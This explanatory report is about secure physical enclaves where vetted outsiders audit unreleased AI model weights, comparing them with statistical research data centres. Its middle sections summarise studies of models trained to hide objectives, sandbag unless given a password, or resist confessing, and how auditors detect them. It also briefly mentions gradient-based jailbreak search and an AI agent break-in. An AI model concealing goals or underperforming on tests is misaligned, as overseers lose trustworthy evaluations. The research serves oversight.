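# Secure physical research enclaves for studying proprietary AI models

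## What is a secure research enclave for AI models, and why propose one?

A secure research enclave for AI models is a guarded facility in which approved outside researchers work directly on a company's unreleased model. Staff supervise them, the computers inside have no connection to outside networks, and nothing leaves until a reviewer has checked it. Its users would be academics, independent auditors and government testers who study what a model can do and how it works inside. As of late 2026, the enclave remains mostly a proposal. It combines the guarded rooms used by intelligence agencies with the checking of results done by statistical offices that let academics work on confidential records.

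The proposal responds to a dispute in which outsiders ask for more access to AI models and companies resist because they fear for their trade secrets and private data. In November 2026, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) still called the dispute unresolved. It cites the outside investigation that followed a break-in by OpenAI's software agents at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance, and they could not query the main model involved.

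A research enclave is a guarded physical place, whatever chips it contains. Computer engineers use "secure enclave" to mean a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware feature that isolates a computation and can prove which code ran. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) uses "enclave" this way when it describes running a company's model inside a protected part of a user's own device. So does *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), in its account of a trial with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute on Nvidia's H100 chips, which had so far covered only small systems outside production. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) uses "Weight Enclaves" to mean isolated sections of a company's network, each inside one physical facility, that hold the machines with direct access to the weights. Such a network could supply the computers for a research enclave.

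### Weights, activations and gradients

A language model is a very long calculation, and its weights are numbers in that calculation that are set during training and then stay fixed. Much of the calculation repeats one step. A layer of the model takes a list of numbers *x*, multiplies it by a table of weights *W*, adjusts the product *Wx* further, and passes on the result. These lists are called activations. They exist only while the model runs, and they differ from input to input. A gradient measures how much a score of the output, such as the probability of a harmful answer, would change if one weight or one part of the input changed slightly. Developers use gradients to train a model, and researchers later use them to search for inputs that make it fail.

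This report's running example is a model with a trillion weights, each stored in two bytes. The weights take up 2 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. The example is invented, but its scale is realistic. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) puts the storage needs of the most capable models in the terabytes. According to RAND, a thief who has the file also needs the computing power to run the model and its architecture, the plan of how the layers fit together. The computing power cost an estimated less than half a cent per thousand tokens in 2024 (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the architecture may be possible to infer from the structure of the weights. Training OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, so a thief avoids nearly all of the expense.

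Activations can reveal a model's weights. If a layer multiplies its input *x* by a weight matrix *W* with *n* columns, anyone who records *n* linearly independent inputs and the corresponding products *Wx* can solve for *W*. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) warns that although a small subset of the weights may be safe to share, products of weights and activations may allow someone to reconstruct the parameters. A rule against copying the weight file would not prevent this, so an enclave has to check everything that leaves it.

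### Degrees of access

In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) define three access levels based on how far into the model a researcher can reach and how much the developer discloses about it.

| Level | What the researcher can reach | What the developer discloses |
|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Outputs for any chosen input, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Little, such as the standing instructions the model receives and a list of its safeguards |
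| AL2, grey-box | Some internals, such as the probabilities of the next word or selected activations; fine-tuning on the researcher's own data | A substantial amount, such as the methods of the company's own tests |
| AL3, white-box | Weights, activations and gradients, with freedom to change them | Comprehensive documentation, including full internal test reports |

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on new data, and researchers classify this kind of access differently. Casper and colleagues count it as white-box access. Charnock and colleagues count ordinary fine-tuning as grey-box access, the middle category, and call access white-box only if researchers can also change the training objective.

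The older paper also describes "de facto white-box" access, which is close to what an enclave is meant to provide. A researcher with this access can run any process on the model, but only indirectly, and cannot copy the parameters. In the paper's table of audit techniques, it differs from full white-box access only in the row for copying. An enclave aims at the same result by physical means. The researcher works with the whole model inside a room, where walls, guards and a check at the exit are used to prevent copying, as software would be in a remote interface.

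### Why not simply share the weights?

Companies can keep the weights on their own servers and give researchers an application programming interface (API), which lets a researcher's program send requests and receive answers. Outside evaluators often get only this black-box access, which rules out most study of the model's internals. Richer interfaces are possible, but Casper and colleagues regard building one that is comprehensive, flexible and secure as an open research problem. Goyal and colleagues note that even through a plain interface, outsiders can infer some of the model's characteristics, extract training data, or train an imitation of the model.

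The opposite approach is to give researchers a copy of the model's weights. They can then run any experiment they want, but the company loses control of the copy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that nobody can recall weights once they are public.

On 24 February 2023, Meta offered LLaMA, a set of four language models with between 7 and 65 billion parameters, to researchers who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence. It said it would approve applicants case by case, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. A week later someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and copies spread by torrent, which lets people share files without a central server. Meta filed takedown requests. Meanwhile, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, users rehosted the files, ran the largest version on a single Nvidia A100 chip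 and got the 13-billion-parameter version working on a MacBook. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that Meta had ended up in the worst position, with a model still fairly closed to the general public but open to every malicious actor who looked for it.

In June 2023, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal asked Meta how many researchers it had approved and by what criteria. Their letter, which Hawley's office published as *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, also asked whether the company had considered an API or "a more limited sandbox provided by Meta". Such a sandbox is roughly an enclave, though the senators did not say whether they meant a building or software.

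Around 28 January 2024, a user named "Miqu Dev" posted a 70-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral on Hugging Face, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. VentureBeat quoted Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, as saying that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked a compressed and watermarked copy of an old model. Mensch did not ask for its removal but suggested that the poster might consider attribution. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* took the comment as a joke.

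The LLaMA leak is the closer precedent because Meta was sharing weights for research, although some people suspect the leak was intentional. Mistral had shared its model with business partners who were developing applications. Neither leak is reported to have involved an auditor. In both cases, a working copy was on someone else's machine. This is good evidence against handing out copies, but it doesn't show how well a guarded room would protect a model, since neither company used one.

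More recently, in April 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's Mythos model had leaked, although Anthropic had limited it to about 40 companies. David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, estimated that thousands of people in those companies had probably had access. This suggests that approving even a few dozen organisations can give thousands of people access, though it does not establish that anyone copied the weights.

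### The secure reading room

In 2024, Casper and colleagues proposed that a developer could host auditors in a secure research environment on its own premises and give them unrestricted white-box access there. The auditors would work more flexibly and efficiently than through an API, and the weights would stay on site. As a precedent, they cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries into nuclear facilities. They acknowledge that, without outside law, it is unclear whether companies could hold visiting auditors to the rules as firmly as they hold employees, who are already bound by confidentiality agreements.

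Apollo Research (2024), which tests AI models and whose staff co-wrote the paper, summarised it that April and called the place a "secure room (SCIF)". A SCIF, or sensitive compartmented information facility, is a room built and accredited to United States rules for handling classified intelligence. *Take SCIFs, it's dangerous to go alone* (Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish, 2024), published on 1 May, centred its proposal on such a room. Auditors would hand over their phones and belongings at the entrance. The room would block sound and electromagnetic signals, guards would stand outside, and staff would regularly search it for hidden devices. Inside, auditors could do as they wished with the model, but they could not carry paper or flash drives in or out.

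The enclave's security relies on limited bandwidth, because a person with only a screen and a keyboard can move very little data compared with the size of a model. If someone smuggled in a camera and filled the screen with 10,000 hexadecimal characters at a time, each photograph would capture 5,000 bytes. Copying the example model's 2 terabytes would take 400 million photographs, or 100 million if the weights were compressed to a quarter of their size.

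Volkov and colleagues also propose a less strict version, a locked-down laptop with no USB port, printer output or video connection. Its operating system would do little more than identify the user and open a tunnel to the company's research system. The company could watch for unusual activity and lock the machine remotely. The same bandwidth argument applies, but nobody searches the user, and other people may be able to see the screen.

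The proposal, which describes itself as an opinion article, states a belief that such rooms "can easily be cost-effective" in AI hubs and universities, but defers the analysis. Universities that already have SCIFs might lend them, and temporary rooms might be set up on demand. The rooms would also need computers able to run the largest models, or a link to some, which could open this research to academics who have no such hardware. A footnote asks whether working in a SCIF would cut an auditor's productivity by 20 per cent, by a factor of two or by a factor of ten, and leaves the question open. At a factor of ten, a month in the room would yield about three days' worth of ordinary work. *Frontier AI Auditing* gives a rough figure of several million dollars a year for audits at its two highest levels of assurance, but that covers whole audits and does not show what a room would cost.

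### One visit, from application to result

The steps below show how a visit to an enclave might go. They come from research data centres, security practice in other industries and the proposals above, not from an enclave in operation.

A university researcher suspects that the example model sometimes asserts a statement while its activations represent the statement as false. In her application to the enclave, she describes the experiment, explains why API access would not be enough, and lists the results she hopes to take away. Research data centres, the controlled facilities where approved researchers analyse confidential statistics, assess similar applications using the Five Safes framework, which covers the project, the people, the setting, the data and the outputs. The enclave's staff then screen her, ask about conflicts of interest and have her sign a confidentiality agreement.

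The researcher writes her code at home and tries it on a small stand-in model. Staff then inspect the code and load it onto the isolated machines, where the company has already installed the weights. Casper and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for remote work, in which auditors develop their tests on mock versions of a model and then submit them to run on the real one.

On the day of her visit, the researcher leaves her phone and laptop at the entrance and an escort takes her in. Her account gives her access only to what the project needs and expires on a set date, and the system logs the files she opens and the operations she runs. The requirement to leave devices at the entrance comes from the reading-room proposal. Charnock and colleagues list escorts, expiring accounts and narrow permissions among the safeguards that other industries already use, and they name activity logs as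 a further protection.

Her experiment resembles a real one, in which Goyal and colleagues used up to 3,000 queries per model to train lie detectors on four openly available models. Each detector was a probe, a small classifier that reads activations, with at most 30,000 parameters. Suppose the example model has 100 layers, each passing on 20,000 values. Recording one position in one reply would then produce 2 million activations, or 4 megabytes, and recording one position in each of 3,000 replies would produce 12 gigabytes.

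At the end she asks to take out a chart of the probe's accuracy, the probe itself and the recorded activations. The chart is a few kilobytes, and a reviewer can read it in a minute. The probe is about 120 kilobytes at four bytes per parameter, and the reviewer has to think harder about it because the researcher made it from the model's internals. The 12 gigabytes of recordings stay in the building. It matters a lot who employs the reviewer, because a company could use the same check to hold back an embarrassing finding. In the investigation at its offices, OpenAI had the right to redact any non-public information from the report.

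After approval, the researcher receives her files, her account closes, and she can publish. She also leaves with whatever she remembers, which no search at the door can detect. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes weights, which a company can hold on a few guarded servers, from the techniques and design know-how behind a model, which are often compact enough to leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Access to the weights can reveal some of those techniques. The room therefore protects the 2-terabyte file of weights far better than it protects an idea that fits in a sentence. To protect ideas, the company has to rely on its choice of visitors and the agreements they sign.

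## Which research needs the weights themselves?

Researchers can run most tests of what an AI model can do without an enclave, by sending the model questions and reading its answers. The argument for enclaves depends on a smaller group of methods, which involve computing gradients, altering activations or retraining the model in ways that ordinary interfaces do not allow. These methods had mixed results in experiments from 2025 and 2026.

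Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager examined researchers' needs in *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models*, a 2023 report for the Centre for the Governance of AI. Goyal and colleagues cite it for the view that the access a researcher needs depends on the type of research. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) draws on it to argue that existing APIs lack the depth and flexibility that much research requires. Charnock and colleagues cite it, along with other work, on the value of letting researchers control sampling, the procedure that picks each next word from the model's probabilities, and fine-tune the model with their own training objective.

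*Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) has a longer list of what outsiders need: fine-tuning, activations and other internals, details of the training data, and the "base model", which is the version before a company trains it to behave as an assistant. The list also includes earlier and smaller versions of a model, which companies often withdraw. Several of these don't require access to the weights. For instance, a company can offer the base model through an API.

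Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access (AL1) could be enough for a minor update, and grey-box access (AL2) for a model with a large jump in capability. They reserve white-box access (AL3) for cases such as a step change in capability or a release decision that depends on the result. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without saying what that means in practice. Charnock and colleagues believe their three levels correspond respectively to the code's standards of "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. On that reading, white-box access goes beyond the code's "state of the art" standard.

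### The least access each method needs

A capability test measures how many of a set of tasks, such as finding flaws in software, a model can complete. AL1 is enough if the company supplies a version without refusal training and switches off its filters. Otherwise, a low score may reflect the safeguards rather than the model's ability. AL2 makes the measurement more precise because researchers can read the probability of each word and calculate the chance of a particular reply in a single pass. Without those probabilities, they would need about 10,000 samples to see a reply that the model gives once in 10,000 attempts.

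In a refusal test, the researcher sends harmful requests, often in disguise, and counts how many the model turns down. This test also needs only AL1, but it can cover very few of the possible inputs, so a good score is weak evidence about the rest. Charnock and colleagues add that black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding jailbreaks (inputs that defeat the safeguards) and backdoors (hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off).

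Fine-tuning can bring out an ability that a model has but does not show. The researcher trains the model on a few correct examples and tests it again. A large jump in the score after so little training suggests the ability was already there. The company can run the training on its own servers, so AL2 is enough. Only changing the training objective requires AL3.

Gradient-based search is a more systematic way to look for failures. The researcher defines a score *s(x)*, such as the probability that input *x* leads to a harmful reply, and computes its gradient ∇*s(x)*. She then moves the input a small step η in the direction that raises the score, to *x* + η∇*s(x)*, and repeats. Text comes in whole words, so in practice researchers often use the gradient to choose which words to swap. The method needs AL3 because the calculation runs backwards through the model's layers.

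A probe, the small classifier in the visit described earlier, needs activations from examples with known labels, such as lies and honest replies. AL2 can supply these if the company agrees to return them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Researchers then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. Training a sparse autoencoder takes many more activations than training a probe. In the example model, one layer's activations for one token take up 40 kilobytes, so training on a billion tokens would require 40 terabytes of activations, 20 times the size of the weights. Because activations can reveal weights, a company has good reason to keep that much data in the building.

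Other interpretability methods, which try to explain a model's behaviour from its internals, differ in whether they read activations or change them. The logit lens applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer to show which words the model would favour if the calculation stopped there. An activation oracle is a second language model trained to answer questions about activations. Both methods only read activations, so AL2 could in principle support them. Steering adds a chosen list of numbers to the activations to see how the behaviour changes, so it needs AL3.

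Checkpoints are copies of the weights that a developer saves at different points in training. Comparing them can show when a behaviour appeared. *AI Integrity* (2026), which deals with backdoors and secret loyalties, recommends that developers run automated black-box and white-box tests at every checkpoint. An outsider needs only AL1 to compare the answers of two checkpoints. Comparing their internals requires AL3 for both and twice the storage.

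### The auditing games

The best-known experiment on access is *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained a model to please the reward model, the program that grades a model's replies during training, and to conceal that objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), three teams found it, and the team with only API access did not.

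The result fits the argument for white-box access, but it is weak evidence that access to the weights alone helps. Only one team worked through the API. According to Goyal and colleagues, the successful side had the training data as well as the weights, and either could explain its success. If the data mattered most, an enclave that held only the weights would miss much of the benefit. *AI Integrity* also advises auditors to combine tests of the model with an audit of its training data.

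The UK AI Security Institute ran a harder game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), with models that hide their abilities during tests. One team prepared five models. Two performed below their real ability unless the input contained a password, and three were benign but had odd habits meant to cause false alarms. A second team had 160 person-hours to tell them apart using transcripts, prompts and probes. It classified one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagging model and flagging all three benign ones. The probes identified one sandbagging model but also raised false alarms, and the team found the probe results hard to trust.

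The team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, but still classified only two of the five correctly. However, training on a single correct answer from the relevant test restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. The same training sometimes improved innocent models too, so a higher score did not prove concealment, though this hardly matters to someone who only wants to know how capable a model is. Ordinary fine-tuning was the most useful method in the game, and it needs AL2, not a copy of the weights. The evidence comes from one investigating team and ten models over two games. Taylor and colleagues also caution that a password-locked model may be easier to unlock than one that underperforms for reasons of its own.

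### Benchmarks in which internals added little

Games with human teams are hard to repeat, since players who have learned the answer cannot play again. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the humans with an AI agent. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, and gave each version one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They also trained the models not to confess. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with each model and in most trials had one additional tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the researchers repeated this 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

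With chat alone, the agent found the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58 per cent without access to the model's internals. It used a helper model to write many different openings, which the target model continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on the models with the strongest training against confession. In one version of the model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, the agent found the bias in 1 of 16 runs by chat, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, 14 with an activation oracle and 15 with a black-box tool.

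Part of the problem was that the agent sometimes drew the wrong conclusion from the right evidence. For example, in a model that cheated on programming tests, one autoencoder revealed features related to the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. A human expert might have done better with the same evidence.

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to keep a secret, such as a particular word or the user's gender, while still acting on it. Black-box methods again did better than white-box ones. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders helped an automated auditor guess the secret, but prefilling worked better. In prefilling, the researcher writes the start of the model's answer, for example "My secret is:", and lets the model finish. Cywiński and colleagues count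 this as black-box access, though some of their methods need features that standard APIs do not offer, such as letting the model complete a user's half-written message. For such audits, a more permissive API may be more useful than a secure enclave.

These comparisons don't show whether a white-box tool gives the auditor new information or only prompts better questions. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed a benchmark to separate these two effects. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. Some models explained their rule truthfully, some gave no explanation and some described a false rule. An automated auditor saw ten decisions and had to predict the rest.

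The paper also gives an upper limit on what a white-box tool can add. Let *Y* be the model's answer to a new question *X*, let *D* be the decisions already seen, *V* the model's own explanation and *W* the tool's output. The best possible gain in accuracy satisfies

gain ≤ √(½ · *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*)),

where *I* measures how much *W* reveals about *Y* to someone who already has *D*, *V* and *X*. If *I* is zero, the tool cannot help, however impressive its output looks. If *I* is 0.005 nats (a nat is a unit of information, about 1.44 bits), the gain is at most 5 percentage points.

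In tests by Zhong and colleagues, an auditor without explanations predicted 75 per cent of models' decisions correctly from examples alone, and 79.7 per cent with the best gradient-based method. The gain grew to about 10 points when the auditor saw only three examples. The logit lens, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing, which maps how features influence one another, gave no reliable benefit. When models explained themselves truthfully, the auditor reached 81.8 per cent by asking them, more than with any white-box method. The models had only 2 billion parameters and their rules were artificial, but Zhong and colleagues argue that tools which fail under such easy conditions are unlikely to work in real audits.

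The gradient methods did better because they measured which facts changed the decision, while the other tools mostly picked up which facts were present in the input. This matters for an enclave because gradients require AL3 and reading activations does not.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, Google's open-weight Gemma 3 27B misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. When an investigating agent renamed two misleading parameters, the error fell to 1 in 30. The researchers used many such experiments to build a test in which an AI system predicts whether a given edit would change a model's behaviour. Versions of the system that could use an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder or a tool that describes activations in ordinary language did no better than the version that saw only the transcript.

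A weak investigator is unlikely to explain this result, because it held for three families of strong models, including Anthropic's Opus 4.8. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but the activation-describing tool's outputs linked the two as cause and effect in only 0.6 per cent of the relevant cases. The test was narrow because the system could read activations but not change them. This ruled out steering and similar experiments, which someone with the full weights could run. But the experiments that settled each case needed only edited prompts and repeated sampling, and cost about $1 to $2 per investigation.

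### Tasks for which internals do help

Goyal and colleagues measured the value of access on three tasks. In one, an auditor estimated how differently a small classifier treated two groups of people. Access to the classifier's internals reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditor's own model was large enough. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between average outputs, which the auditor can see without access to the internals.

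Internals mattered much more when the auditor had to detect cheating by the developer. The simulated developer sometimes answered a query with the classifier's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues scored detection by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random dishonest case above a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With only the yes-or-no outputs, detection stayed at about 0.5 however many queries the auditor made. Access to the raw output score raised AUROC by 0.08 on average, and access to the internal layers raised it by about 0.11 more. Remote auditors face this problem because they have to trust that the answers come from the right model and the right input. A researcher who runs the model herself avoids substituted answers, but she still needs proof that the company installed the right weights.

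For lie detection in large language models, a probe trained on 3,000 examples without access to the model's hidden layers scored 0.90. With access to one hidden layer, a probe scored 0.92 with 100 examples and 0.98 with 3,000. Each further layer added at most 0.01 on average. A company could therefore provide almost all of the benefit by releasing activations from a single layer rather than the full weights. Scores fell sharply on unfamiliar kinds of lies. With the most data and full access, the average dropped from 0.99 to 0.67, and in some cases the probe did no better than guessing. A researcher studying the example model in an enclave would need to test her probe on several kinds of lies before trusting it.

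### Can open-weight models stand in?

Where the model is named, every experiment described here used open-weight models, including versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral. Anyone can download these and compute gradients, change activations or train autoencoders without asking a company. This is a strong argument against building an enclave to develop new methods. Open models also let other researchers repeat the work, which is difficult when the model is kept in an enclave. Researchers may even be able to compare checkpoints using OLMo 2 instead of a proprietary model, since its developers have published its training data and the whole training process.

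The argument is weaker when a researcher wants to apply the method to a closed model. Goyal and colleagues found that a lie detector with only the reply text scored 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral, and that full access raised those scores by 0.08 and 0.21 respectively. They warn that an access rule based on one model may be wrong for another. If open models differ this much, a result from one is a poor guide to how much access a particular closed model would require.

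How a model was trained also affects how well interpretability tools work on it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared 61 small models with deliberately planted quirks, such as a preference for Italian food or a habit of bringing up submarines. The researchers used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Interpretability tools still found the quirk easily in some models and barely at all in others. When the quirk was mixed into a normal stage of training, as might happen in a real model, the tools often did worse than when it was added in a separate step at the end. The tools usually did worse still on models that had learned the quirk by imitating another model's outputs.

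The models had only about a billion parameters and harmless quirks, so the effect may differ in size in larger systems. Still, the finding suggests that a tool that works on a planted behaviour in an open model may fail on a natural one in a closed model, and that a poor result on a stand-in does not prove the tool would fail on the real system. Outsiders who do not know how a company trained its model cannot easily build a stand-in that resembles it.

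Open models may also lack the ability being studied. If a dangerous ability first appears in a closed model, researchers cannot study how it works internally in an open model until one catches up, and by then the company may have released the closed model. This delay matters little for general questions, such as how language models represent falsehoods, but researchers cannot use a stand-in at all to determine whether a particular product contains a backdoor, hides an ability in tests or has safeguards that a gradient-based search can break.

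An enclave is therefore easiest to justify when a question concerns a particular closed model and the method needs gradients, changes to the model's internals or very large numbers of activations. The table shows the result of this test for each kind of research, assuming that companies offer reasonably good remote access for AL1 and AL2. If a company refused, researchers would have more reasons to ask for an enclave.

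| Research | Least access | Would an open model do? | Is an enclave justified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developing new interpretability methods | AL3 on some model | Yes, for most of the work | No |
| Capability tests | AL1, with filters off | No | No |
| Refusal tests and jailbreaks by prompting | AL1 | No | No |
| Measuring unequal treatment of groups | AL1, with many queries | No | No |
| Fine-tuning to bring out hidden abilities | AL2 | Only to develop the method | No, unless the researcher needs her own training objective |
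| Probes for lying | AL2, often one layer | Only to develop the method | Only if the company will not release activations |
| Comparing the answers of checkpoints | AL1 | Only for general questions about training | No |
| Gradient-based search for failures | AL3 | Only to develop the method | Yes |
| Steering and other changes to activations | AL3 | Only to develop the method | Yes |
| Training sparse autoencoders on a closed model | Activations in bulk, so AL3 in practice | Only to develop the method | Yes on access, though evidence of benefit is weak |
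| Searching the internals of a model and its checkpoints for backdoors | AL3, preferably with training data | Only to develop the method | Yes |

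## How do statistical research centres let outsiders use confidential data?

Statistical offices have long received requests much like those AI researchers now make. Economists and social scientists often need complete business, household and tax records that the offices cannot legally publish. The offices let approved researchers analyse these records in research data centres and check every result before it leaves. Thousands of people use these centres, so they are good evidence of how an enclave might run day to day. However, the centres protect a different kind of secret, and some of their rules would defeat the purpose of an enclave.

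The United States has a network of Federal Statistical Research Data Centers (FSRDCs), mostly on college campuses and inside Federal Reserve Banks. The network had 37 sites in September 2025, according to the Census Bureau's *Federal Statistical Research Data Centers*. When the 20th site opened, the Census Bureau (2015) counted about 700 researchers working on more than 200 projects.

The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) runs the Secure Research Service. It began in January 2004 as a set of standalone computers and is now a cloud platform, according to HDR UK's *The Secure Research Service*. In July 2026, ONS listed 868 current projects and 254 that had started in the previous 12 months. The service has more than 6,000 accredited researchers, about 1,900 of them active at any time, and 142 datasets, according to *Office for National Statistics (ONS)* (2025) by ADR UK, a partner that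 helps fund the service.

### From proposal to published table in the United States

Suppose an economist wants to measure how the closure of a large factory affects small firms nearby. Published tables are too coarse, so she needs the Census Bureau's records on individual businesses. An administrator at her nearest centre helps her draft a proposal, which she submits through a portal shared by 16 federal statistical agencies and units. According to the Census Bureau's *Restricted-Use Data Application Process*, she must show that public data cannot answer her question, that the work is feasible and has a statistical purpose, and that it offers the Bureau at least one of 13 recognised benefits.

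At least two subject experts review the proposal, and other staff check its disclosure risks and whether the data are available. The Census Bureau allows up to 12 weeks for a decision. The Congressional Research Service's *Census Bureau Data* (2025) gives 12 to 24 weeks for applications through the portal, depending partly on how many agencies' data a project needs. Projects that also need a state government's approval can take longer.

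After approval, the economist applies for Special Sworn Status, the legal standing that lets an outsider see the records. She undergoes a background investigation and takes a lifetime oath of confidentiality. The Bureau advises applicants to allow at least three to four months. According to the FSRDC's *Researcher Handbook* (2026), she faces the same penalties as a Bureau employee if she discloses confidential information: a fine of up to $250,000, up to five years in prison, or both.

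The Census Bureau does not charge researchers directly for its data, but the host institution may charge for the room, according to the Bureau's *FSRDC Network Fees*. The National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS), which also supplies data through the network, charges at least $3,000 per project and may charge another $1,800 for a sworn-status application. Renewing an NCHS project after three years costs a further $1,500, according to the center's *Fees and Invoicing*. Researchers who want the Bureau to prepare their own records on individuals for linking with its files should expect to pay at least $25,000 per dataset.

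Inside the centre, the economist works at a thin client, a terminal without a hard drive that displays a session running on the Bureau's servers. The site holds no census or tax files. The terminal has no email or internet access, and she may not bring in a laptop or a USB drive. She can keep her phone and listen to downloaded music, but she may not make calls, send messages or browse the web in the room. Most researchers can enter at night and on holidays, when there is little or no staff support. The reading room that Volkov and colleagues proposed for AI auditors is stricter and bans phones.

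The researcher cannot load files into her project herself. She emails her code to the administrator with a form, and Bureau staff upload any outside data. When she has a result, she submits it with a description of the underlying sample, and two officials check that it does not reveal confidential information about a particular firm. The review usually takes at least six weeks. Until the officials approve the result, she may not tell anyone outside the centre even whether the effect was positive or negative. The Bureau then emails her the approved table, and she can publish it.

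The economist must also write at least one working paper for the Bureau, and a technical report detailed enough for others to reproduce the work. If a journal's referees ask for more analysis after the project has ended, she can apply to reopen it at most twice, for up to a year each time. An AI enclave would need a similar arrangement. It would have to keep the exact version of the weights and the software that ran them, because referees may ask for another test after the company has replaced the model.

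If each stage takes as long as the Bureau advises, the economist spends about seven to eight months waiting for approval, sworn status and cleared results, not counting the time she spends writing the proposal or doing the analysis. Academics studying a general question might accept such a delay, but it would be too long for a test that has to finish before a company releases a model. An enclave could shorten the wait by vetting people before they have a project.

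### The British version

The UK approves people and projects separately. Researchers obtain accreditation through one system, and those who want to use the Secure Research Service apply for each project through another (ONS, *The new systems for project and researcher accreditation now live*). A team can also use the project system to request more data, extra time or a change of scope (ADR UK, *Introducing the Project Accreditation Service for the Secure Research Service at ONS*, 2025). The UK has three times as many accredited researchers as active ones, so it has a large pool of people who have already passed one of the two checks. An enclave could use a similar pool for urgent work.

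The British service relies less on dedicated rooms. Researchers connect from approved locations around the country to the central platform, where the data stay. ONS's *2022 SRS Year in Review* counted 172 connection agreements with 110 organisations, 70 per cent of them academic.

Researchers who use such a system depend on its owner's plans. ONS has stopped taking new applications for external research on its Integrated Data Service, but promised to keep the older Secure Research Service running indefinitely (*Important update on the Future of the Secure Research Service (SRS)*).

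### What is known about breaches

Official figures cover the use of these centres much better than their failures. ONS's quarterly figures count projects but not breaches. The FSRDC handbook requires researchers to report an actual or suspected breach immediately, but that requirement does not make the frequency of breaches public.

Two better-documented incidents concern the Census Bureau's wider computer systems. HSToday describes an attack on servers that Bureau staff used to access its networks remotely. The attacker used a publicly available exploit and changed user account data, but failed to create a backdoor. The inspector general later commissioned a simulated attack and claimed that the testers had gained unauthorised access. The Bureau replied that the testers had failed to get in on their own and that it had then given them special internal access, according to The Record's *Census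 Bureau disputes inspector general claim that hacking team gained unauthorized access*.

Neither incident is evidence of a breach at a research centre. But all the US centres connect to the same research server, so a successful attack on it could expose far more data than a careless visitor to one room. An AI company that copied this layout would have to protect the server at least as carefully as the rooms.

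### How the Five Safes work

ONS organises its rules around the Five Safes. *The Five Safes as a Privacy Context* (Bailie and Gong, 2025) dates the framework to 2003, when its purpose was to give researchers access to ONS's detailed records. Statistical offices in Australia and New Zealand also use it, and South Australia wrote it into law in 2016.

The framework divides the risk of sharing data into five parts:

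- **Projects:** whether the proposed use is lawful, ethical and of public benefit.
- **People:** whether the researchers have the skills and commitment to protect the data, and an institution behind them.
- **Settings:** how well the room, computers and monitoring prevent misuse.
- **Data:** how sensitive and detailed the records are, and what the office has removed or altered.
- **Outputs:** whether the results could reveal something about a particular person or business.

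The framework's central idea is that an office can be lenient on one dimension if it is strict on others. Supporters compare it to a graphic equaliser, the row of stereo sliders that adjust different parts of the sound. For instance, an office might give researchers very detailed records but admit only vetted people and check everything they take out.

Bailie and Gong illustrate this with four ways of sharing statistics. They rate how much control the office has over each dimension, and describe the ratings as simplified and heuristic.

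| Way of sharing | Projects | People | Settings | Data | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public files | Very low | Not applicable | Very low | Low | Very high |
| Download by registered users | Low | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Research data centre | High | High | Very high | Low | High |
| Synthetic data with validation | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |

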